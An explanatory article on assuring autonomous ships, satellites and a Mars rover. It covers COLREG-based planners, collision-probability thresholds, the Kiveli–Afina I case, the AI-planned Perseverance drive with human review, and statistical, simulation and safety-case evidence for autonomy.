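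"Good seamanship" is what competent mariners would do, including much that nobody has written down, such as keeping well clear of a fishing fleet whose boats may turn without warning. Judges take advice on it from nautical assessors. In the collision case *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges sat with two assessors, a captain and a rear admiral.

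Some researchers replace sharp limits with *fuzzy logic*, in which a vessel can be "close" to a degree between 0 and 1. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system that combines distance, speed and manoeuvring ability into grades of response, such as "slightly adjust" and "strongly avoid". This prevents abrupt changes of behaviour at an arbitrary limit, but the developer still has to decide what degree of closeness to assign to each distance.

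The MASS Code doesn't settle these questions. IMO asks for timely action in accordance with COLREG and adds that avoiding one danger should not create another intolerable risk.

The permission to break the rules is probably the hardest part to code. Software that never uses it will sometimes keep a ship on a lawful course into a collision, but using it freely makes the ship unpredictable to everyone else. Developers can reserve it for cases in which no lawful manoeuvre would avoid a collision. But by then the ships are close together, and a small error in predicting the other ship's track could mean that the unlawful turn causes the accident.

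### How planners choose a manoeuvre

A *rule-based planner* applies COLREG the way officers learn it. It classifies the encounter, looks up the duty and carries out a matching manoeuvre. An inspector can read the code and work out why the ship turned. These planners are weakest when an encounter falls near the boundary between two classes or involves several ships. For example, a ship being overtaken should hold its course, but it must also give way to a second vessel crossing from starboard. *Sim2Sea* (2026) describes such planners as interpretable but finds that they struggle in congested waters.

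An *optimising planner* tries out many courses and speeds in a quick simulation, gives each a penalty score, and picks the one with the lowest. It repeats this every few seconds. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro proposed such a planner in 2016, and *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), which deals with explaining a ship's choices to human supervisors, cites it. A related method works out the *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships held their course and speed, and picks a velocity outside it. Texas A&M's SMART-SEA adviser uses a modified version of this method, according to New Atlas.

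The costs can produce a bad choice even when every calculation is right. Suppose a planner uses this formula:

cost = 1,000 × probability of collision + rule penalty + minutes of delay

A planner that chooses the manoeuvre with the fewest penalty points can break a rule even when a lawful manoeuvre carries the same collision risk. For example, two turns might each leave a collision probability of 0.001, which adds 1 point. Each minute a turn takes also adds 1 point. The lawful turn to starboard takes nine minutes and totals 10 points. The turn to port takes only two minutes and totals 8, including 5 for breaking a rule, so the planner turns to port. Doubling the penalty for breaking a rule would correct this case, but an extremely high penalty would stop the ship from breaking a rule even to avoid immediate danger.

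Optimising planners also depend on predicting how other ships will move, often by assuming that they will hold their course. If the prediction keeps changing, the planner's preferred manoeuvre may change too, and the ship makes a series of small turns. COLREG advises against this because an officer on another ship, watching by eye or radar, may not notice small turns. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for changing the plan.

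Reinforcement learning moves most of this work to the training stage. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), a network controls a simulated ship's acceleration and turning. Training rewards the network for approaching and reaching its destination, and penalises it for harsh control, unusual speeds, coming too close to the other ship and breaking a rule. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In simplified form, if an encounter lasts longer than a set period, the ship must turn far enough by one deadline and end the risk of collision by a later one.

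Their results show that an overall compliance rate can be misleading. A network trained on random encounters complied with the rules in 95.7% of test runs, but in most of those runs no rule applied. When a rule did apply, the compliance rate was 78.3%. It fell to 35.9% on encounters that an algorithm had designed to provoke violations.

Müller and colleagues then trained networks on such difficult encounters. Where a rule applied, compliance rose to about 90% on the random encounters and to as much as 73.3% on the difficult ones, although the second figure is inflated because those test encounters came from the training pool. The networks also reached their destinations less often. On the random encounters, the most compliant network did so in 45.6% of runs, compared with 75.1% for the original.

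All of these runs involved two ships on the open sea, and the other ship obeyed the rules. Training of this kind doesn't include ships that should give way and don't. Other simulations simplify traffic further. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) assumes that other ships move predictably in straight lines. A learned planner may do well in such a simulation by relying on behaviour that other ships won't always show at sea.

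None of the methods is clearly best for every ship. In open water with little traffic, a rule-based planner has the advantage that people can check it. In crowded water, an optimiser is probably more capable, but the owner should ask how it weighs breaking the rules against delay. A learned planner needs the most external safeguards, such as a separate monitor that can block its choices.

### An encounter between head-on and crossing

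On 13 March 2021, the bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided in good visibility in open water off south-west Greece. Quadrant Chambers' *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* (2025), by the barrister who represented *Afina I*'s owners, describes what happened. Twenty-two minutes before the impact, the ships were 8.6 nautical miles apart and their headings were 7 degrees from exactly opposite. *Kiveli* made two small turns to port to leave more room for a starboard-to-starboard pass. *Afina I*'s chief officer considered the situation head-on and began turning to starboard five minutes before the collision. *Kiveli*'s chief officer saw this but did nothing until just over a minute before the impact, when he turned hard to port. *Kiveli*'s bow went into *Afina I*'s cargo hold, and the ships later spent 20 days locked together.

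People made these decisions, but two computers could reach the same result without either malfunctioning. Developers already define a head-on encounter in different ways. *Staying on Spec* (2026) counts an approach within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) defines head-on as opposite headings and crossing as headings at right angles. Taken literally, these definitions leave everything in between undefined.

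In a hypothetical encounter, Ship A heads due north at 12 knots and Ship B heads 187 degrees, slightly west of south, at the same speed. They are eight nautical miles apart and will pass starboard to starboard with only a quarter of a mile between them. Ship A's software uses the 10-degree sector. Ship B's software treats an encounter as head-on only if the courses are within 5 degrees of opposite.

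Ship B is about 5 degrees off Ship A's starboard bow, so A's software classifies the encounter as head-on and plans a turn to starboard. It delays the turn because its developer set "ample time" at six minutes. The ships' courses are 7 degrees from opposite, so B's software classifies the encounter as crossing. Ship A is just under 2 degrees off B's port bow, which makes B the stand-on vessel, so B holds its course.

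Six minutes before the closest approach, Ship A still hasn't turned. Rule 17 now allows Ship B to act. Under the same rule, B should not turn to port for a vessel on its own port side, but A's bearing has shifted to about 2 degrees off B's starboard bow. B's software therefore no longer applies the restriction and turns to port, the quickest way to widen the existing pass. At the same moment, A's software turns to starboard.

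| Action, assuming instant turns | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Neither ship turns | 460 m, starboard to starboard |
| Only A turns, 45 degrees to starboard | 1,270 m, port to port |
| Only B turns, 30 degrees to port | 1,600 m, starboard to starboard |
| Both turn | 120 m |

Either turn alone would have been safe, but the two together leave 120 metres between the centres of the ships, which is less than the length of many cargo ships.

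COLREG already contains a partial remedy. If there is any doubt about whether a situation is head-on, a vessel should assume that it is. Developers can apply this rule by widening the head-on class to allow for measurement error and for other people's definitions of head-on. Ship B's software should have treated 7 degrees as a doubtful case, and therefore as head-on.

A second remedy follows from English case law: software should store its classification of the encounter until the ships are clear. Ship B's software instead rechecked which side A was on and changed its behaviour when the answer changed. The trial judge held that once the head-on rule applies, it continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed, despite any small course changes. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal confirmed that neither ship needs to see both of the other's sidelights for the rule to apply, according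 to Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation the Court of Appeal decides* (2026).

The trial judge assigned *Kiveli* 80% of the blame and said he would have done so even if the encounter had been classified as a crossing situation, largely because its lookout was so poor. *Afina I* bore the other 20% for turning late and not far enough. An autonomous ship may keep a more constant lookout than *Kiveli* did, but it can still turn late, as *Afina I* did, if its developers set "ample time" too short.

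Identical software on both ships wouldn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose ships at 10 and 20 knots are on a collision course, with headings 18 degrees from opposite. The faster ship is 12 degrees off the slower one's bow, but the slower ship is only 6 degrees off the faster one's. With the 10-degree sector, the slower ship's software would classify the encounter as crossing and the faster ship's as head-on. Both would probably turn to starboard and pass safely, but the slower ship's software would wrongly predict that the faster ship would hold its course.

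### Collision probability in orbit

Satellites meet at several kilometres a second, too fast for anyone to watch the other craft and react, so operators predict close approaches hours or days ahead. Many upload their satellites' expected paths to Space-Track.org, a US website, along with estimates of how wrong those paths might be. A US military squadron then screens the paths for close approaches in eight-hour cycles.

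For each approach, analysts calculate the probability of a collision. If the position errors are equal in both directions across the line of approach, and much larger than the satellites, a reasonable approximation is:

probability = R² ÷ (2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

If two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres, a predicted miss distance of 300 metres and a typical error of 100 metres in their relative position, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 18,000. An operator using the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would do nothing, but SpaceX, whose threshold is 3 in 10 million, would move its satellite.

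The decision to manoeuvre is only as reliable as the error estimate behind it. If another operator supplied the same prediction but claimed an error of 50 metres, the calculated probability would fall to about 1 in 3 billion, and neither operator would move. SpaceX complains that it receives such overly optimistic estimates, as well as predicted paths that are physically impossible.

Poor tracking can also hide a danger. If the best prediction is a direct hit but the typical error is two kilometres, the formula gives a collision probability of only 1 in 80,000. The probability is low because the satellites' future positions are so uncertain, and an operator should respond by getting better data.

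### Automatic avoidance and small risks that add up

SpaceX's reports to the US communications regulator are the best public record of how often automatic collision avoidance happens. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) covers the first two periods below, and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* covers the last two.

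| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, so the near-tripling between the first two periods doesn't mean that orbit became three times as dangerous. The latest rise is more informative if the threshold stayed the same, but it also reflects a larger fleet. In the most recent period, SpaceX's newer satellites each manoeuvred at a rate of about 46 times a year, and its older ones about 36. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres.

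The latest total works out to more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day, too many for people to plan one by one. Most of them were not near misses. If every approach had carried exactly the threshold probability of collision, the expected number of collisions from skipping all 207,152 manoeuvres would have been about 0.06. The true figure is probably higher, since many approaches must have exceeded the threshold.

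A large operator needs a low threshold because small risks add up. Suppose a constellation ignores a million approaches a year, with an average collision probability of 1 in 10 million. The expected number of collisions is 0.1 a year, which gives about a 63% chance of at least one in ten years. An operator with a few satellites that ignored 1,000 such approaches a year could expect one collision in 10,000 years. With a looser threshold, the average ignored approach might have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the large constellation would expect ten collisions a year. A collision would also scatter debris across other operators' orbits, so they have an interest in the threshold too.

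### When both satellites move

Automatic avoidance works best when only one side moves. Suppose two satellites are due to pass at the same height and each operator, unaware of the other's plan, raises its satellite by one kilometre. They will still pass at the same height. If neither operator publishes the change in time, the next screening will use two outdated paths and may show ample distance between them.

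In the spring of 2021, the US military warned OneWeb, a British satellite company, that one of its satellites might collide with a Starlink satellite while climbing to its working orbit. OneWeb put the predicted miss distance at about 58 metres and the probability of collision at 1.3%. According to OneWeb, SpaceX switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could plan a manoeuvre knowing the other satellite would not move. SpaceX later told the regulator that the probability had never reached the level at which a manoeuvre was necessary, and that OneWeb had exaggerated the danger. Although the companies disagree about the risk of collision, the incident shows that an automatic system can be a hazard to another operator who doesn't know what it will do.

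When another operator's satellite passes through SpaceX's orbits, SpaceX now divides responsibility for manoeuvring by time. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while the approach is still well ahead. Closer to the approach, responsibility passes to SpaceX, which can move its own satellite if the first manoeuvre failed or was too small. This is a good arrangement because it provides a second chance without letting both sides act at once. It requires the two operators to have made contact, which SpaceX says is often difficult with Chinese and Russian operators. If SpaceX can't reach an operator, it moves its own satellite and has to rely on the other one staying on its predicted path.

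### How sea and space settle who gives way

At sea, the geometry of the encounter and the type of vessel determine which vessels must manoeuvre. Two crews who have never spoken can each work out their duties from what they observe, regardless of the other's nationality or employer. This works only if both classify the encounter in the same way, and a radio call may not resolve a disagreement. *Afina I* radioed *Kiveli* at about the time of *Kiveli*'s final turn, too late to change anything.

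Spacecraft operators have no binding equivalent of COLREG, so who moves depends on agreements, habit and which craft can manoeuvre. A dead satellite is like a ship that has lost its steering, which every vessel able to manoeuvre must avoid. When both satellites work, the more cautious operator tends to move. By SpaceX's count, satellites not covered by agreements manoeuvred to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026. Two equally cautious operators with no agreement might both move.

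Each field could borrow from the other. Satellite operators need a default rule for encounters between operators with no prior arrangement, such as one that decides who gives way by orbit or by time remaining. Autonomous ships would benefit from publishing their intended manoeuvres in advance, as cooperative satellite operators do. But fishing boats and yachts may not receive these messages, so an autonomous ship would still have to move in ways that people can understand by watching.

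### Driving on Mars

A rover has no traffic to avoid, so a wrong manoeuvre usually means driving onto ground that traps or tips it. People on Earth have traditionally set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart, and Perseverance's AutoNav chooses a path between them by comparing routes on its terrain map. AutoNav can steer around a boulder that people missed, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* notes that it maps the ground only from the rover's own viewpoint and can't plan very far ahead. It may therefore choose a clear path that leads to a dead end. Soft sand is also harder than rock to recognise from its shape. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

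Claude is a general-purpose model, so before it planned the two drives of December 2025, JPL's engineers gave it data and guidance from years of driving the rover. It then identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in the orbital images, and joined ten-metre segments into a route. It reviewed and revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

JPL's engineers then used their digital replica of the rover to check more than 500,000 variables, confirm that the flight software would accept the commands, and predict the rover's positions and any hazards. The human drivers also reviewed the route. At one narrow corridor, photographs taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images, and the drivers divided the route there into finer steps. Anthropic describes the changes as minor.

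The human review probably mattered more than readers might assume from the number of simulated variables. A simulation can show that a rover will follow its commands correctly across the modelled terrain, but it can't reveal ripples missing from the model. Claude had not received the ground-level photographs. NASA JPL says that Claude used the same images and data as human planners and created the route without their input. Anthropic says that the drivers had extra images and used them to change the plan. The simplest explanation consistent with both accounts is that Claude drafted the route alone and people then edited it.

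AutoNav also limited the consequences of a poor waypoint, since the rover still chose its own path during the drive. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that lets the drivers examine afterwards why AutoNav chose one path over another. If Claude had placed a waypoint behind a large rock, AutoNav could probably have steered around the rock or stopped. It would have offered less protection from a waypoint in soft sand, the kind of hazard the drivers corrected for.

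The two drives covered 456 metres without a reported problem, which shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. Neither organisation published a comparison with routes that human planners drew for the same ground, or a count of the waypoints that people changed. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, which is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the figure, and the saving would shrink if drivers had to check every route as closely as they checked these two. In a fair test, people and the model would separately plan the same drives from the same images, and drivers who didn't know who or what had planned each route would mark the errors.

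## Judging the evidence that the system is safe enough

An accident-free record is the most obvious evidence that an autonomous craft is safe, but it would have to be extremely long to prove much on its own, because serious accidents are rare even on conventional ships.

### What an accident-free record can prove

Suppose a system has a probability p of an accident on each voyage, and that voyages are independent of one another. The chance of n voyages without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

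(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the accident rate per voyage after 300 voyages without an accident. If the true rate were higher, the chance of completing all 300 without an accident would have been less than 5%.

The rule also applies to years of operation. Suppose conventional ships of some type have one collision per 1,000 ship-years (one ship-year is one ship operating for one year). To show with 95% confidence that autonomous ships collide no more often, their owner would need 3,000 ship-years without a collision, which would take ten ships 300 years.

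| Collision-free experience | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of this record if the ships are as safe as conventional ones | Chance if they are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ship-years | 1 per 17 ship-years | 95% | 61% |
| 500 ship-years | 1 per 167 ship-years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 ship-years | 1 per 1,000 ship-years | 5% | Practically zero |

Autonomous ships that were exactly as safe as conventional ones would have only a 5% chance of passing the test of 3,000 ship-years without a collision, because they would average about three collisions in that time. A shorter record can still expose a bad system, since ships with ten times the conventional collision rate would almost certainly have a collision within 500 ship-years.

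Japan's four autonomous ships had less than four ship-years of approved operation between them by early October 2026. Even if none has had a collision, that is only enough to rule out a collision rate of about one per ship per year or higher.

Landers have made so few attempts that 3 ÷ n is too rough, so it is better to calculate the limit exactly. If a lander has a success rate s, the chance of five successes in five attempts is s⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives s = 0.55, so a company that has landed successfully five times out of five can claim with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 55%. To claim a success rate above 95% with the same confidence, it would need 59 successes in a row.

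All of these figures are reliable only if future trials resemble past ones. Five landings on flat plains are weak evidence about a landing beyond a crater rim. If a ship has officers aboard, its record also measures the software and the officers together. The owner should therefore log every intervention and use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. Under the MASS Code, ships should store operating data for at least 30 days. That may be enough to investigate an accident, but an owner who wants to study a year of interventions will have to keep the data for longer.

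### What simulation adds

In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) consider it nearly impossible to get enough test coverage from real operations alone. They think the problem is worse for ships than for cars because shipbuilders often design a vessel for one job instead of mass-producing it.

A simulator can supply the missing trials. If a ship meets other vessels 500 times a year, one collision per 1,000 ship-years is one per 500,000 encounters, and the rule of three requires 1.5 million encounters without a collision. If each simulated encounter takes a second of computing time, 100 processors can run them all in about four hours. A simulator can also stage encounters that would be too dangerous to try with real ships, and repeat them exactly after a change to the software.

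But these runs are evidence about safety at sea only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Suppose the simulator leaves out something that occurs in one real encounter in 10,000, such as a tug towing a barge on a long line, and the software causes a collision in a tenth of those cases. That alone would result in one collision per 100,000 encounters, five times the target rate, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal it.

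Løvoll and colleagues, most of whom work for DNV, used a simulator to test how accurately a ship needs to locate other vessels. They added random errors to the other ship's measured position, ran the same encounter 1,000 times at each level of error, and recorded how close the two ships came. In a crossing encounter, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect measurements to about 330 metres when the typical error was eight metres or more. In a head-on encounter it fell less, from 374 to about 365 metres, and only with larger errors. A developer who tested only head-on encounters would have underestimated how accurate the ship's sensors need to be.

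In the crossing encounter, the ship also made about seven course changes of more than 10 degrees even with perfect measurements. COLREG calls for a few obvious manoeuvres, and Løvoll and colleagues suspect a weakness in the planner they chose. They acknowledge that the simulator had no wind, waves, currents or shallow water, and that they did not base the errors on measurements from real sensors.

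A *mixed reality* test puts a real vessel among simulated ones. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel describe a system at the German Aerospace Center that they used to test a collision avoidance function without endangering the crew. The vessel's real rudder, engine and delays are part of the test, so the designers don't have to model them. But a simulated ship doesn't reflect light or radar, so testers have to feed its position into the software, and the test provides little evidence about whether the sensors would detect a real ship.

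### The MARIN tests and the 55 benchmark encounters

MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported that MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, had tested navigation software from the British company Robosys in 55 simulated traffic scenarios designed by DNV. These included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships. MARIN also tested the software near the shore, among fishing vessels, in random encounters, and in dense traffic based on AIS records.

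According to the article, MARIN obtained scores for safety, predictability and compliance with COLREG. The article doesn't include the scores or the number of scenarios the software handled correctly. It describes MARIN's testbed as able to validate such systems only "once mature", although the headline uses the word "validates". Under the MASS Code, validation means proving that a system is safe in real-world operations, which a simulator can't do by itself.

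MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (May 2026) calls the testbed a proof of concept. MARIN built it over 18 months for Singapore's defence technology agency and COMMIT, the Dutch defence procurement organisation. To choose scenarios, MARIN consulted experienced seafarers and analysed AIS data from two sea areas. It then scored two collision avoidance systems, but the announcement doesn't name them or give their scores.

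Robosys and MARIN have also worked together since 2018. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports that in 2020 they announced a testbed that would use an earlier Robosys product as its benchmark. If the current testbed grew out of that work, its measures may favour software that behaves like Robosys's. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a buyer should ask MARIN how it calculated the results and how other systems scored.

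The DNV scenarios come from *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues. In the simplest, another ship approaches almost head-on from 11 nautical miles away, and the two will collide in 15 minutes if neither turns. The harder scenarios combine two or three encounters, which can impose conflicting duties. The set covers only power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so it omits the separate rules for fog and the duties towards sailing and fishing vessels.

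Pedersen and colleagues intended the 55 scenarios only for rapid "pre-screening". If the software fails one, the developer should fix it and start again. If it passes them all, much larger tests should follow, because a slight change in speed, course or position can completely change what the software does. The researchers supply a program that generates as many variations as the tester wants. The 55 scenarios are not a random sample of real encounters. Even if they were, a perfect result would show only that the software fails in fewer than about 1 in 18 encounters.

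The scenarios are also free to download. In its *maritime schema*, a standard format for describing such tests, DNV invites system developers to use the scenarios. Outsiders can therefore check the tests, but a developer can also adjust the software until it passes, so a certifier should add variations that the developer hasn't seen.

Scoring the results requires judgement too. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, by Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, proposes numerical measures of compliance with COLREG as the basis for a "road test" for autonomous vessels. The scores depend on choices about how to apply the rules. DNV's scenario generator, for example, treats courses within 5 degrees of opposite as head-on by default. A scoring program that did the same could penalise a ship for cautiously treating courses 7 degrees from opposite as head-on.

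### Searching for failures

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. Suppose a planner fails only when the bearing, speed and distance each fall within a range covering 2% of the possible values. All three would do so in 0.02³ of encounters, or 8 in a million. A tester who ran 10,000 random encounters would have about an 8% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Search-based testing uses each result to choose the next test. An algorithm runs a batch of encounters, measures how close the ships came, and makes small changes to the most dangerous ones. It keeps the changes that bring the ships closer and repeats this until they collide or it can't bring them any closer. In *adaptive stress testing*, a related method, a learning algorithm controls disturbances such as sensor errors or another vessel's turns. It earns a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the disturbances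 were likely, which discourages implausible cases.

Such a search deliberately concentrates on difficult cases, so its failure rate, like the rate in Müller and colleagues' difficult encounters, is not the rate to expect at sea. To estimate the real rate, testers have to work out how often each kind of encounter occurs. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it may have stopped at a moderately dangerous encounter and missed a worse one. After fixing failures, a developer should run a fresh search, because the fixes may have created new failures.

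### The limits of formal verification

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Engineers use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that software meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. For example, they might try to prove that a network never commands a turn to port when another vessel is close ahead.

In many networks, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero, depending on its input. A small controller with two layers of 32 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations of active and inactive units. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining them, or calculate approximate bounds on the output. But each action the controller takes affects its next input, so the bounds widen with every step and may eventually become too wide to prove anything.

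Hobbs and colleagues conclude that these methods work only for systems with few variables and over short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control. Recognition is hard to verify for a different reason, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a boat. A proof about a controller relies on equations for how the craft moves, so it may not hold if the real craft behaves differently. Engineers can more realistically prove properties of a simple monitor that limits what the network may do.

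### Testing in stages before a space flight

Hobbs and colleagues ran increasingly realistic tests of a neural network that pointed a small satellite. The network had to aim a sensor in a chosen direction and keep it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simulations on ordinary computers, then ten with the network running on the same type of processor as the satellite's, then eight that added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board. They then tested the network in orbit.

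In every stage, the network's commands changed the simulated satellite's motion, and that motion determined what the network received next. Traditional spacecraft tests often play back recorded data instead. Playback can confirm that the software runs, but it can't show whether a series of decisions gradually makes things worse.

The processor tests showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that the calculation of those commands contained an error. Finding such problems was the main value of these tests, since even ten perfect runs would support a success rate of only about 74%.

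The satellite behaved in orbit much as it did in ground tests that the team reran after the flight, using its actual starting position and motion. The match shows that the team's models were good, but they could not have predicted the flight so closely beforehand. The hardware tests also did not include faulty sensors or actuators, so the match applies only to a satellite whose sensors and actuators are working.

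### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the overall claim down into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. The fragment below uses invented results for the 130-metre container ship.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Within its operational envelope, the ship has no more collisions than a conventional ship |
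| Supporting claim | In visibility of at least two nautical miles, the system misses no more than 1 in 100 small boats that come within one nautical mile |
| Evidence | Testers approached small boats 300 times, and the system detected the boat in time on every approach |
| Argument | By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a miss give an upper bound of 1 in 100 |
| Assumption | The approaches were independent and resembled those on the ship's route |
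| Objection | The testers used the same two boats throughout, off one harbour in June |

The objection defeats the argument even though the test results are accurate. If 5% of boats were invisible to the detector, a random sample of two boats would have a 90% chance of including none of them. The applicant could test many more kinds of boat, or restrict the claim to boats like those two. The full safety case would also need to show that the ship chooses a safe manoeuvre once it detects a boat, and that it reaches a fallback state when visibility drops.

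Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such cases. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a learned component. Its users turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, then justify in turn the training data, training process, tests and how they installed the component in the system. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole craft, including what it does outside its intended operating conditions. For a ship with a learned camera system, AMLAS would help support the claim about small boats, and SACE would help support the claim about collisions.

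DNV's 2023 recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems likewise treats the AI component as part of a larger system. Løvoll and colleagues' experiment illustrates how this can work. An assessor starts with the distance at which ships should pass, uses simulation to find how large a position error the planner can tolerate, and requires the sensors to stay within that limit.

DNV also helps develop such products. Its *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a project with a ferry operator, two Kongsberg companies and a Norwegian university to develop and deploy decision support for navigators. This work probably makes DNV's assessors more competent, but a flag state that relies on them should check that the people who certify a product didn't help design it.

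A safety case can also become paperwork to support a decision people have already made. In 2006, the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. One way to reduce this risk is to pay an independent reviewer to look for objections, and to publish the answers with the case.

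### When good evidence no longer applies

A failure rate measured on one route may not hold on another. Suppose a system fails in 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters but in 1 in 100 encounters with fishing boats. If fishing boats account for 2% of encounters on the trial route, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 3,400. On a route where they account for 20%, the same software fails in about 1 in 480 encounters, a rate about seven times as high. An owner can adjust for this only if the testers reported results for fishing boats separately and met enough of them to measure the rate.

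If ten ships receive a new software version every three months, each version accumulates only 2.5 ship-years before it is replaced. Even a record with no collisions then gives an upper bound of more than one collision per ship-year. The owner can combine the records of several versions only by arguing that the changes between them didn't matter. That argument is easier to make when an update changes a display than when it replaces a network's weights.

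IMO calls for an additional survey after major modifications, such as updates that may affect the software's "compatibility, security and stability". A retrained network could be compatible, secure and stable but still turn the ship in a different direction. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a flag state can also require a survey after retraining, but the Code doesn't define "major".

Pedersen and colleagues recommend logging all simulated tests and repeating them before installing an update. This *regression testing* can reveal whether an old fault has returned or a previously safe manoeuvre has changed, but it may miss a new fault in an encounter that nobody has tested. The owner can also run the new version alongside the old one, without letting the new one steer, and examine every case where the two disagree.

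Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to use fixed networks at first, then networks updated periodically from the ground, and perhaps eventually networks that train on board. If a network kept learning in orbit, there would be little opportunity to test each change before it took effect, and nobody has established how to verify such a network.

A hundred ships running the same software accumulate operating experience quickly, but they also share its faults. Grosvenor and colleagues cite research on digital control systems in nuclear plants that identifies software faults present in every identical copy as the main concern for common-cause failure.

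A long record without accidents is poor evidence against a shared fault with a rare trigger. Suppose each of 100 ships has a 1% chance of an accident each year. If the accidents are independent, the fleet has only a 37% chance of a year without one, so its owner will soon discover the problem. Now suppose instead that one shared fault, such as software that mishandles a particular date, has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident on all 100 ships at once. The fleet still averages one accident a year, but it has an 82% chance of going 20 years without any.

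The usual defence is *design diversity*, in which separate teams write programs for the same job. It helps less than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A fleet owner can also limit the damage by installing each update on a few ships first, although this won't reveal a fault that needs a rare trigger.

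### Claims that AI aids make ships safer

Collisions are rare, so a company that wants to show the benefit of an AI lookout aid has to count something more frequent, usually close encounters. This is reasonable in principle, but the result depends on who did the counting and what they compared the count with.

In The Maritime Executive, Torsten Pedersen describes immediate safety improvements at Seaspan after his team began using Orca AI's data, but the article gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group. Besides installing a warning system, the team analysed how captains manoeuvred when entering and leaving port, gave them feedback, recognised the best performers and raised risky patterns with local pilots. Any improvement could have come from this coaching, from the alerts on the bridge or from both. Pedersen led the installation and Orca AI sells the product, so both have an interest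 in its success, although Pedersen does not simply promote the technology, as he also insists on skilled crews.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of a new aid from other changes. Suppose close encounters fall by 30% on ships with the aid and by 20% on similar ships without it, perhaps because traffic was lighter that year. The aid then accounts for a reduction of only about 12.5%. Owners often install new equipment first on the ships with the worst records, and those ships would probably improve somewhat after an unusually bad year even without it.

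The method of counting can also mislead. If the company counts encounters from AIS data before installation and from the new cameras afterwards, the total may rise only because the cameras detect boats without AIS. If the vendor's software classifies close encounters, an update could lower the total without changing how the ships behave.

An owner installing the system on 100 ships could test it fairly by choosing the order of installation at random and using the ships still waiting as the comparison group. An outside analyst would count close encounters for all 100 ships from AIS data, using one fixed definition. The count would exclude boats without AIS, and halving close encounters wouldn't necessarily halve collisions, but the result would be far stronger evidence than a captain's or manager's impression.

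### Learning through limited deployment

Developers can't anticipate everything in a simulator, so they eventually have to try the system in real traffic. Pedersen and colleagues expect that an autonomous ship will need a pilot period with extra crew after its normal sea trials. They also warn that this period mainly uncovers common failures. Some situations may arise only once in 100 or even 1,000 years of operation.

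Even a limited deployment can provide useful data quickly. Suppose officers on ten ships have to correct the software in 1 in 100 encounters, and each ship has 500 encounters a year. The fleet will record about 50 corrections in its first year, enough to estimate the correction rate to within about 30%. The owner can then investigate each correction and see whether the rate falls.

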